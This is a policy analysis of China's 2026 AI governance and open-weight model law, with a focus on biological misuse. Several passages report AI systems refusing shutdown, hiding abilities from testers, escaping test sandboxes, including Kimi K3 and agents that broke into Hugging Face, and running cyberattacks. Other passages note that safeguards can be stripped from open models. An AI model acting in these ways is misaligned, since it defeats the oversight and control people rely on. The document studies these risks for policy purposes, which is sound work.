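Xi spoke on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI gathering, which he had not attended before. In The Wire China's translation, he told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Webster translates another part of the line as "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took his remarks as proof that China was committing itself to open models regardless of the risks.

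That reading is hard to defend given the rest of the speech. Xi offered four views on how AI should develop internationally. The first was about openness, shared benefits and innovation, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control.

Xi also said that the authorities should pay close attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Webster cites Matt Sheehan, who points out that Chinese leaders use "control" to mean more than keeping AI systems from acting against their operators' wishes. They may also mean control over political content, companies or foreign technology. They could also be concerned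 about a terrorist using a downloaded model, but Xi did not mention biology or weapons in any of the passages that Webster, The Wire China or The Straits Times quoted.

Neither the support for openness nor the emphasis on security was new. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from the 2017 national AI plan. Pairing openness with security recalls Xi's 2014 statement that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". China's 2023 rules on generative AI also commit the state to emphasising development and security equally. Webster reads the speech as expressing a conflict that the leadership recognises but has not resolved.

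That is the best reading of the words, although officials moved faster to promote open-source AI than to address its risks. Other departments published a plan to promote it on the day of the speech. The main document on risk came two months later, from a standards committee that cannot make law. But in August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation.

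### The July plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The plan, from the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments, covers eight areas of international cooperation on AI. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists five of them: supplying more high-quality data, widening access to computing power, promoting open source, expanding the use of AI and training people in digital skills.

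The plan encourages countries to build international open-source AI communities together. It calls for a global open-source ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed". The departments also promise closer cooperation under the AI Plus initiative and more help for developing countries. At the same time, the commission published ten examples of Chinese AI cooperation abroad, the third such collection in three years.

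The 2025 Action Plan had made similar promises. The new plan is notable partly because it came from the commission, China's main economic agency, which coordinates AI policy across the government. Chinese diplomats supported open source in 2025, and a year later the commission was including it in its own plans for work abroad.

The words "secure" and "well-governed" allow for restrictions, but the Shanghai government's summary mentions neither weapons nor any test that a model must pass before release. Other parts of the plan could make powerful open models easier to use. Wider access to computing power would mostly help universities and businesses in poorer countries. It would also weaken one of the few practical barriers to misuse that remain after a developer releases a model's weights, unless suppliers checked what their customers were doing.

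China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to conduct much of this diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang put the idea forward at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. By September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described the organisation as an authoritative and open platform. The committee wants such platforms to help countries align their AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and eventually to produce a global framework with broad support. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Singapore was considering an invitation to join a "China-led AI bloc", presumably this organisation.

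An organisation with this remit could address dangerous biology in open models, for example by agreeing on a shared test and asking developers to run it before release. Countries that build their services on Chinese models would have an interest in the results. But TC260 gives the organisation only general tasks, and a body whose purpose includes spreading Chinese AI may be reluctant to start by restricting it.

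The United States could also ignore standards from such a body. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a background guide for participants in a policy dialogue, treats that summer's diplomacy as evidence that the two countries are moving further apart.

### Framework 3.0, September 2026

TC260 released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's official release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, the CAC's centre for data and technical support, and other research institutes and companies.

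The Framework's preface repeats Xi's line about strengthening risk awareness and ensuring security and controllability almost word for word, and makes it a guiding principle. The first chapter gives development and security equal weight, but the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority". Both a regulator who wanted to restrict a model and a company that wanted to release it could therefore cite the Framework.

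#### Open and closed models

TC260's most important warning about open models, in a clause on unreliable safety mechanisms, is that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update or repair every copy. The committee had already warned in Framework 2.0 that flaws spread through open models and that criminals could train malicious versions, and it now explains why such misuse is hard to prevent.

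The same clause lists faults in closed models. Their developers design the safeguards alone and centrally, so the rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Users cannot adjust the safeguards to their needs. TC260 also thinks these safeguards often account poorly for the context of a request.

In July, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The incident illustrates the complaint about context, since investigating an attack can look much like preparing one. Biologists with legitimate questions about viruses face a similar problem.

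TC260 does not say whether open or closed models are more dangerous, and for many purposes there may be no general answer. For biological misuse, however, some of the faults it lists are more serious than others. A closed model's opaque rules may frustrate legitimate scientists, but its developer can still correct the rules. Openness makes it easier for independent testers to find a dangerous ability, which helps most if they find it before the public can download the weights.

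The criticism of closed models also suited Chinese diplomacy. The day before the Framework came out, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. TC260 could admit a weakness in the open models China promotes without conceding that the American approach was safer, because it criticized closed models too.

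#### Agents, attacks and catastrophic risk

Most of the new material in Framework 3.0 is about AI agents. TC260 gives agents and robots their own sections on risk, and an appendix on managing agents takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. Framework 3.0 warns in its preface that AI may be starting to improve itself, at a speed and in a direction that people might be unable to predict or control.

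The committee supports these warnings with reported cases. One box describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. Another covers models that carried out multi-step cyberattacks without help. Both kinds of behaviour had been in the news since the previous edition. The use of these cases fits Webster's expectation that a demonstrated danger will influence Chinese officials more than a theoretical one. It also suggests that biology could receive less attention until a biological incident occurs.

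In its opening principles, TC260 calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, without defining "catastrophic" or naming anyone to do the work. In a separate principle, it calls for timely measures against risks to human survival and development. By any ordinary reading, both principles would cover an AI-assisted pandemic. They would also cover an AI system that escaped human control, which the preface and the first case box discuss much more.

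Norms of this kind could eventually limit open-weight releases if governments agreed on a level of biological capability that nobody should make freely available. The committee doesn't suggest this in the principle, but its account of open models implies that such a rule would have to apply before release.

#### The regulatory sandbox

TC260 also wants regulators to use "regulatory sandboxes", which let a company try out a new product under official supervision, often with a limited number of users and some protection from penalties for honest mistakes. These differ from testing sandboxes, the sealed computer environments in which engineers run models they do not trust. Kimi K3 got around a British testing sandbox in August.

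TC260 aims to leave room for new technology to fail and be corrected while keeping the risks under control. This can work well for a medical chatbot, because a hospital could try it with a few hundred patients and the regulator could stop the trial if the advice was bad. Open weights don't allow such a trial. A sandbox could still be useful in the weeks before release, when a developer might give the weights to selected testers to look for dangerous abilities. Regulators would have to design the sandbox for that purpose and end it with a decision on whether to publish the weights.

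In state broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research described a broader system of testing. Companies would assess their own systems, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks. Testers would change their tests as the technology developed. The Straits Times reports that, under Chinese standards, outside organisations and security researchers would test and audit open models.

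Much of this system did not yet exist. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's centre for data and technical support, which helped draft the Framework, acknowledged in the same CNR report that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. This makes it less likely that the summer's releases were based on thorough tests. If officials lacked a routine way to test guardrails in September, they probably had no routine way in July to find out how much a model could help with a pathogen.

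#### Prohibited uses and legal force

Chinese state television described one part of Framework 3.0 in stronger terms. In an interview that the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网 reprinted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that the Framework specifies prohibited acts and draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models, but did not list them. By this description, the prohibitions cover what users do with a model, not the developer's decision to publish its weights.

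Rules for users could do some good, for example by prohibiting Chinese companies from removing a model's safeguards before offering it to customers. They would have little effect on someone planning a biological attack or on people outside China.

The guest, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, confirmed that the Framework is not mandatory. He compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct, and said that companies could win users' trust by following it. He also said that there was no fixed balance between safety and development, and that stricter measures should apply where the risk is higher. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English version of the interview, gave foreign readers a milder account than viewers in China got, because it includes the call to manage the safety of the open-source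 ecosystem but omits the prohibited acts and red lines.

#### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Framework 2.0 had contained the committee's most detailed warning about weapons, that training data and retrieval tools could give terrorists the knowledge to make them. Neither Wen nor the experts in the CNR report discussed what the new edition says on the subject, so their accounts do not show whether TC260 strengthened, repeated or cut back its warning. State media emphasised agents, robots, supply chains and cooperation between regulators and companies.

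On 10 September, four days before the release, Concordia AI reported in a newsletter headline that China's AI regulator, the CAC, had flagged "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". "AIxBio" is shorthand for risks that arise where AI and biology meet. The CAC's public warning that month shows that it was concerned about these risks, but a warning is not a condition on releasing a model.

A passage in Framework 3.0 is also relevant to biological weapons. TC260 explains that knowledge and sensitive information from the training data remain hidden in a model's parameters, and that skilful questioning or an attack may bring out the sensitive part if developers do not make the model "forget" it. The committee names leaks of data and personal information as the harm, but instructions on handling a pathogen could be extracted in the same way. Forgetting is one of the few safeguards that could remain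 in a model after others download its weights. A company that built tools to remove private data from a model could try to use them on dangerous biological knowledge, though researchers have not yet found a method that reliably survives retraining.

### The talks between the United States and China

The Chinese and American governments had several chances in 2026 to discuss open models and biological weapons. Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, where both sides showed interest in working together on AI "guardrails" and agreed to set up further government talks. The Wire China cites American media reports that the summit's agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government officially confirmed these topics.

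If the reports were right, the two governments planned to discuss a problem very close to the one in this debate, since a terrorist group that misuses a downloaded model is a non-state actor misusing an open-source tool. However, biology does not appear in the reported wording, which applies equally to criminals who use open models for hacking.

Before the May summit, American analyst Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that a non-state actor who used AI to develop a biological weapon could pose catastrophic risks to both the United States and China. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes his view that reducing such risks will eventually require cooperation. McGuire also thought China had little willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety.

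Experts from the two countries had already found some common ground in unofficial talks. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, a podcast episode recorded at a United Nations conference, R. David Edelman draws on seven years of such talks about AI and national security. One subject is both sides' concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Participants can speak more freely than diplomats but cannot commit their governments to anything.

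In June, The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) proposed open-weight models as a practical starting point for cooperation between the two countries. Chinese policymakers value open models for upgrading industry and reducing the effect of American chip controls, while American officials worry about losing influence over technology that developers everywhere use. The article acknowledges that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

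That temptation may be hard to resist because China makes most of the leading open models. An American proposal to restrict the release of dangerous weights would mainly affect Chinese companies, and Beijing could dismiss it as another export control. A proposal based on a shared biological test might be easier to accept if both countries applied the test to their own models. The United States would then have to say what it would do about an American open model that failed.

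By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI near the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Some American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for slower development. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. Few analysts expected much from the meeting, and Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) told readers of *AI Safety* to "expect little agreement".

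On the day the talks began, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that few people were asking the critical question of what the US government should do about open models. Hedlin argued that the United States should make safer open models a national priority because it would otherwise leave the field to China. This policy would give developers an alternative to Chinese models but would not remove any Chinese model from the internet, so it would do more for the average user's safety than for protection against a determined attacker.

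Nathan Paxton of NTI urged Trump and Xi to discuss AI and biological weapons at the same meeting. His argument concerns governments more than terrorists. It is hard to tell what a state intends to do with biological tools because they can be used for both medicine and weapons. Leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival, and suspicion in one area spreads to others. If American politicians describe AI as a source of overwhelming power and try to shut China out of it, Chinese leaders might begin to suspect American intentions in biology too. Each side could then take defensive steps that the other sees as threatening.

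Paxton says this is possible but does not claim that it is happening. The possibility is still a good reason for the two governments to discuss biology directly, since without talks each has to guess. Open release might ease part of the problem, because a country that can download capable models has less reason to feel shut out, but it would also make access easier for small groups.

The White House announced two agreements on AI from the summit: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the governments to contact each other about incidents. Neither side agreed to slow AI development, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) and *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026). Trump had written before the summit that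 he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. García Herrero writes that the leaders otherwise achieved little beyond a two-month extension of their trade truce and a promise to meet again in China.

Neither SCSP nor García Herrero lists biological weapons or open weights among the results. Xi called on the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, which could easily cover both subjects. They may also have come up in private, but there is no public evidence that either was a separate item on the September agenda. Open-source misuse was reportedly included in May, but this did not lead to any announced commitment.

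The incident channel would be of limited use in a biological attack involving an open model. Nobody monitors a copy running on a private computer, so the first sign of misuse might be a disease outbreak with nothing to connect it to AI. The dialogue could be more useful because it covers risks in general, and the two governments could use it to compare tests before companies release their models. Chinese policy did not turn against openness in the weeks after the summit. When Beijing introduced new export controls on AI in October, Concordia AI described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

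## Whether any Chinese rule limits the release of weights on biological grounds

As far as the published record shows, no Chinese rule in force in December 2026 bars a developer from releasing a model's weights on the grounds that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public, and its binding biology rules mostly cover pathogens, laboratories and research. A draft export catalogue from October 2026 comes closest to a limit. It treats open-sourcing an AI technology as a form of export, but the developer would get a licence automatically.

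A hypothetical company in Hangzhou trains a general model that is unusually capable in virology. It uploads the weights to Hugging Face under the MIT licence to attract customers, with no wish to help an attacker, and runs no chatbot or API of its own. The table shows which instruments could affect that upload.

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers publishing weights? | Names biological danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
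| Interim Measures, Articles 2, 17 and 22 | Yes | Probably not, if the developer offers no service | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Yes, but it sets tasks for the state | No | No |
| Science ethics review measures of 2023 | Yes | Only if a reviewer makes it a condition of the research | Yes, for some research |
| Scholars' draft AI laws and proposals | No | Some would | At least one does |
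| Biosecurity Law, Articles 34, 61 and 62 | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
| Export Control Law, Articles 2 and 12, and the 2024 dual-use regulations, Article 2 | Yes | Possibly, on a broad reading | Yes, as part of weapons of mass destruction |
| Draft export catalogue of October 2026 | Only its temporary registration duty | Yes, with an automatic licence for AI | Yes, in separate entries on pathogens |
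| Criminal Law, Articles 25, 114 and 125 | Yes | Only if the developer means to help a crime | Yes |
| Civil Code, Article 1165 | Yes | Only after harm, and if the developer was at fault | No |
| TC260's Frameworks | No | They warn about open models | Yes |

### The rules for AI services

The Interim Measures are China's main binding rules on generative AI. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

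Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers a generative AI service, including through "a programmable interface or other means" (Library of Congress translation, 2023). The Hangzhou company does not run its model for anyone, so it is probably not a provider. The duties in the Measures are also written for a provider that has users. It must handle their complaints, act against those who break the law and correct the model when it produces banned content. The company could do none of this for copies on other people's computers. A determined regulator could still argue that posting weights is one of the "other means".

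Even some providers can launch without a security assessment. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for one before launching. Article 17 of the final version limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in the Library of Congress's wording, and these services must also file their algorithms with the regulator. The CAC can read those words broadly enough to cover most popular chatbots. But because the test is about influence over the public, a small hosted service might not need an assessment even if it gave virologists excellent advice.

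If another company in China downloads the Hangzhou model and builds a public chatbot on it, that company becomes the provider and has to deal with the CAC. The Measures therefore make whoever hosts a model responsible for checking it. This duty doesn't apply to someone who runs the model privately or to a host outside China that serves only foreigners.

The CAC would also struggle to extend the Measures to biology. Article 1, in Digital Policy Alert's translation, cites the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress as the basis for the rules. It also refers generally to other laws but does not name the Biosecurity Law. An agency needs a basis in higher law to add to companies' obligations, so the CAC would probably want a clearer one before requiring a virology test for every open model.

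Regulators have kept this service-based approach in newer rules. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes it as softer overall than the draft but stricter on protecting children. The same month, the CAC published draft rules on digital avatars. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* says they apply to avatar services offered to the public. Neither the regulation nor the draft rules would affect a company that only uploads weights.

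The Cybersecurity Law adds little. Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring. The law also forbids people to supply programs made specifically for breaking into networks and similar attacks, but it has no equivalent ban for biology. If it did, the word "specifically" would still exempt a general model with many harmless uses.

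The law also requires suppliers of network products to fix security flaws and warn their users. The argument for applying this duty to downloadable models is weak. A lawyer could call such a model a network product and say it is flawed because users can remove its refusals, but the duty concerns flaws that let someone attack the product's users, and a person who used the model to plan a biological attack would be the user.

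### Ethics review

Ten Chinese government, academic and military bodies, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued general measures on ethics review in 2023. These cover research that could create ethical risks for life, health, the environment or public order. Organisations that do sensitive work in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee to review projects before they begin.

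An annex to the measures lists research that needs a second review by outside experts. One entry covers the synthesis of new species that could greatly affect human health or the environment. Three others cover AI: systems that combine people and machines, models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where health or safety is at stake. No entry covers an AI model that could help someone do dangerous biology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology kept the three AI entries in the separate draft measures on AI ethics that it published in August 2025.

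The Hangzhou company's model doesn't fit neatly into any of these entries. The company's ethics committee, if it had one, could still ask what information about pathogens the model could provide, and approve the project only on the condition that the model be published safely, but nothing requires it to. The company would also choose most of the committee's members, who would usually meet long before anyone knew how capable the finished model was.

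In May 2026, TC260 also published its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, which Morrison Foerster lists among China's non-mandatory documents.

### Draft AI laws and the proposal for a negative list

A general AI law could close the gap, but the best-known drafts come from scholars. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote its Model Law on Artificial Intelligence as independent research, without a request from the legislature or the State Council. By spring 2026, a group at Nanjing University had produced what Concordia AI counts as the third such proposal, a short law of principles that would leave the details to later regulations. Such a law might pass more easily, but whichever agency wrote the regulations would have to decide how to handle dangerous weights.

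Not all scholars want tighter rules for open models. The academy's model law has included lighter liability for people who share AI free of charge under an open-source licence, provided they disclose enough about it. If the legislature adopted a provision like this without an exception for dangerous capabilities, the Hangzhou company would have a stronger legal position than it does now.

Huang Li, a legal scholar, has made the proposal that most directly addresses biological weapons. In a 2026 article that Cheung and Wang summarise, Huang calls for a "negative list" of models that developers may not open-source. It would include any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons. A major national social science fund supported the research, which shows that the subject is respectable in China but not that the government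 agrees with Huang's proposal.

Huang's wording would need to be more precise to serve as a legal test. Almost any strong general model can explain some of the chemistry or biology behind a weapon, which people can also learn about in a university library. The list might therefore ban most leading open models if read literally. If it were read as banning only models that add substantially to what people can already find, applying it would require evidence of that uplift, which nobody has published for a Chinese model.

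Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a broader scheme in May, at a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened. It has three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file it with regulators.
- Frontier technology of strategic importance would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

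The Hangzhou model could belong to any tier, depending on how officials judged its virology capabilities. The scheme has a practical advantage over Huang's list because the middle tier would require an assessment before a model's release. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining the idea of tiers to ordinary readers. Cheung and Wang see growing support for the idea but note that it had not reached legislation.

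It is uncertain how much scholars influence such decisions. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that many academic debates on AI governance seemed to have little effect on policy. The October export draft came five months after Chen's talk. Like his middle tier, it uses export rules for advanced models, but it drops the demanding part for open-source releases.

### The Biosecurity Law

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021. Its scope, under Article 2, includes biotechnology research, bioterrorism and biological weapons. Article 61 bans developing, producing or possessing biological weapons, as well as inciting, funding or assisting others to obtain them "in any way".

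"Assistance" is broad enough to cover advice, software and data, so it could include releasing a model. But helping someone normally means knowing roughly what that person is trying to do, and the Hangzhou company has offered the same file to everyone, nearly all of whom will use it lawfully. A prosecutor would have a much better case if the company had advertised the model to people looking for weapons, or had removed its refusals and promoted it on that basis.

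Article 62 is a more promising basis for a future limit. It directs departments under the State Council to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that people could use for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to supervise the listed items. A department could list certain models as technology. It would then be acting under a statute that explicitly addresses bioterrorism and biological weapons, a legal basis the CAC lacks under the Interim Measures. No public account of the law describes such a listing.

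The law also has a chapter on biotechnology research. Article 34 bans research and development that endangers public health, and later articles sort projects into high, medium and low risk and require approval or a filing for the first two. Article 85 defines biotechnology research as the use of science and engineering to understand, alter, synthesise or make use of living things. Training a chatbot on a broad collection of text hardly fits that definition, even if the text includes virology journals. Older measures from 2017 also make institutions responsible for grading the risk of their biotechnology projects, but they too were written for people who work with living material.

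A company that grew a dangerous virus in Hangzhou would therefore be regulated at every step, but the same rules would not apply if it published a model that explained how to grow the virus. This difference made sense when published knowledge came mainly from papers, because their authors and editors decided what to leave out. A model can combine many papers, fill in missing steps and answer follow-up questions, which the drafters had little reason to foresee in 2020.

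### The Export Control Law and the dual-use regulations

Export law could also limit the release of weights, because people abroad can download anything posted publicly on Hugging Face. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers goods, technology and services that affect national security or the spread of weapons. In 2024 the State Council replaced separate rules on biological, chemical, nuclear and missile-related exports with a single set of detailed regulations for dual-use items.

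#### Could weights be controlled technology?

Article 2 of the law covers technical documents and other data related to controlled items. Weights are data, but it is less clear whether they relate to an item on a control list. China's dual-use list includes certain pathogens and toxins, and some of the equipment and technology for producing them. If a manual on producing a listed virus would need a licence, a regulator could argue that a model able to write the same manual needs one too.

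The company could reasonably argue that nobody can open a weights file and read instructions in it, that the model's output depends on the question, and that much of its knowledge comes from published papers. A court might find this more persuasive for a general model than for one that a developer had deliberately trained to produce a listed virus.

Every year, the Ministry of Commerce updates the catalogue that exporters use to check which dual-use goods and technologies need a permit. The current edition, *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), came out on 31 December 2025 and took effect the next day. A company publishing a general AI model would have no obvious reason to consult it.

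#### Could posting be an export?

The state has the better argument on whether publishing weights counts as a transfer under the 2024 regulations. The regulations cover transfers from China to other countries, and also Chinese people and companies supplying items to foreigners. They include gifts, exhibitions, cooperation, aid and "other" transfers as well as sales. The company would therefore still be covered if it gave the weights away, and might be covered even if it uploaded them to a Chinese site that foreigners can use.

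The procedure fits published weights much less well. An exporter normally tells the ministry who will receive an item and what they will do with it, and the ministry judges the risk on that basis. A company that publishes weights does not know who will download them. If the rules did apply to the Hangzhou model, officials could hardly review each recipient, so they would have to approve the release for everyone or forbid it.

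#### The catch-all clause

Article 12 of the law requires an exporter to apply for a licence, even for an unlisted item, if it knows or ought to know that the item may be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or if the authorities notify it of such a risk. This is probably the strongest argument in existing law that the Hangzhou company needs permission, because the company knows that its model is strong in virology and that anyone in the world can download it.

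The argument is still weak without some sign of actual misuse. Officials normally apply a clause like this to a suspicious buyer or an unusual order. If a remote chance of misuse were enough, the company would need a licence to publish a microbiology textbook. No public case shows the authorities using the clause against an open model.

The clause could also discourage testing. A company that tests its model and finds that it gives substantial help with a dangerous pathogen now knows of the risk, so it has a stronger duty to apply for a licence than a competitor that did not test. The words "ought to know" reduce this problem, but only if regulators expect companies to test. A published standard on biological testing would therefore make the existing export law more useful without giving regulators new powers.

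Article 9 also lets the government place temporary controls, for up to two years, on goods, technology or services that are not yet on a list. If tests revealed an alarming ability in a model that a Chinese company was about to publish, officials could control that type of model without waiting for the legislature. Webster is right in this sense that Beijing could stop releases by legal means, but only if somebody learns of the danger before the model is uploaded.

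### The draft export catalogue of October 2026

China also controls exports to keep valuable technology at home. Under the Foreign Trade Law, the commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the two ministries' Announcement No. 48 (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

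The announcement covers both AI and pathogens, but in separate groups. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said, in answers to reporters published the same day, that 14 of the technologies would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The ban would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the ban would include the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data. None of these examples concerns a general model that is highly capable in biology.

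#### How the draft treats open source

The Ministry of Commerce's answers show that the ministry regards open-sourcing AI technology as an export, which older law had left unclear. The regulations on technology trade define an export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free upload is not clearly any of those. The ministry now lists open-sourcing AI technology among the kinds of export that would get an automatic licence or similar treatment, so that developers could export almost as soon as they filed.

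The draft also excludes AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) described this exemption to foreign readers but did not mention the automatic licence. The exemption protects people who share a model that is already online, while a developer uploading a model for the first time would rely on the licence.

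Under the draft, the ministry would not treat access through a programming interface, an app or a website as an export of the model, nor a light version that runs on a user's device. It would treat installing a restricted model on computers abroad as an export, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. The drafters therefore distinguish between access to a model and possession of it, which is the distinction that matters for misuse. Yet publishing a model, which lets everyone possess it, would be one of the easiest kinds of transfer to license.

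An automatic licence for open source makes good sense if the government's aim is to know what is leaving China and keep the power to stop it. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Thorbecke in The Straits Times, takes this view, summarising that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can". The licence makes little sense if the aim is to stop a foreign rival from getting technology that China wants to keep, because the rival can download the model too.

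#### What the Hangzhou company would have to do

The company would first check whether its model was on the list. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models* (2026) says the draft targets top-ranked models and advanced agents. Such a threshold would cover the most powerful general models but could miss a smaller model that was exceptional only in virology. The ministry expects exporters to remain free to send most AI technology abroad.

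If the model was on the restricted list, the company would file for a licence after the catalogue took effect and would get it automatically. The ministry's explanation does not make a biological test part of that process. The filing would still be useful to the government, because an official would learn of the release before it happened. The ministries could later turn the automatic licence into a real review by changing a single rule.

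Since 16 October, and until the new catalogue takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting them. The requirement covers transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, changing the technology's owner or controller to a foreign one, and any other case the ministry specifies. The company's MIT licence gives foreigners permission to use the model, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to register.

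The form seems designed for ordinary business deals. Exporters must give details of the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value of the deal, and the Hangzhou company could leave nearly all of this blank. Registration also requires the company only to inform the ministry, not to wait for its approval, so it would not by itself stop the release.

#### The ban on pathogen technology

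The biomedical part of the draft is stricter. The Ministry of Commerce would ban exports of pathogen technology, which it describes as part of a barrier protecting China's biosecurity and human health. The other biomedical entries, on cell and gene therapy and a type of drug made from short strands of genetic material, are mostly meant to keep Chinese companies' best methods under Chinese control.

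*细胞基因治疗和小核酸药迎出口新规，跨境交易安全边界如何定？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, quotes Zhu Haidan of the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, who thinks the pathogen entries are mainly meant to stop high-risk technology from spreading, whereas the others protect industry. Yicai found that the catalogue had never included pathogen technology before, although it had banned exports of human cell cloning and gene editing technology since 2023.

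This rule does set a limit on biological grounds. Whether it covers model weights depends on how the annex defines pathogen technology, and the ministry's explanation does not mention models in connection with it. It would be odd to call the Hangzhou company's general model pathogen technology, but a specialised tool might qualify.

### A biological design tool from a university

Suppose a Chinese university trains a model on virus genomes to design harmless viral shells that carry gene therapies into cells. The researchers publish a paper and put the weights online. The model has no chat window and does not refuse requests, and a skilled user could try to use it to design viruses that infect people more easily.

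The Interim Measures are even less relevant to the university than to the company. Article 2 excludes research institutions that do not offer a service to the public, and the university has not offered one. If it opened a website where visitors could generate genetic sequences, a regulator could call these "other content", but they are very different from the news and chat that the CAC usually worries about.

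Biology rules fit better, because the researchers are trying to understand and alter living things by scientific means, which matches the Biosecurity Law's definition of biotechnology research. The university might therefore have to grade the project's risk, and a high or medium grade would require approval or filing. An official could use that process to ask about publication. But the rules concern how people carry out research and don't cover what a university does with the resulting software. Rules on pathogen laboratories would apply only once someone tried to build a virus.

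The university's ethics committee is the most realistic checkpoint. Unlike a young company, a large university usually has such a committee, with members who know some biology. If the team planned to build entirely new viruses, the 2023 measures might also bring in outside experts. A purely computational project would be less likely to reach those experts, even if its weights let others build such viruses.

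One existing rule, Article 57 of the Biosecurity Law, does restrict openness in biology, but it was written to protect a national resource and people's privacy rather than to prevent biological weapons. Anyone who gives foreigners access to information on Chinese people's genetic resources must report it to the health authorities in advance and supply a backup. The rule might apply to a tool trained on human genomes if its weights revealed some of the data. It would not apply to a tool trained only on viruses, which is the more dangerous kind.

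Under the October draft, the outcome would depend largely on how officials classified the tool. If they treated it as AI technology, it might be too small to be on the list or would get an automatic licence, but its export would be banned once the catalogue took effect if they treated it as pathogen technology. The exemption for material already in the public domain might not apply in that case, since the Ministry of Commerce states it only for AI. Until the catalogue took effect, the university would at most have to register.

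Of all the published instruments, this draft ban could come closest to stopping a release on biological grounds, and it would apply to the kind of model that chatbot rules don't cover. But it would ban exports of a whole class of technology, whether or not a particular tool is dangerous, and the university could still share the same tool inside China if it found a way to limit access to users there. The ban might most hurt researchers who want to cooperate with foreign vaccine developers.

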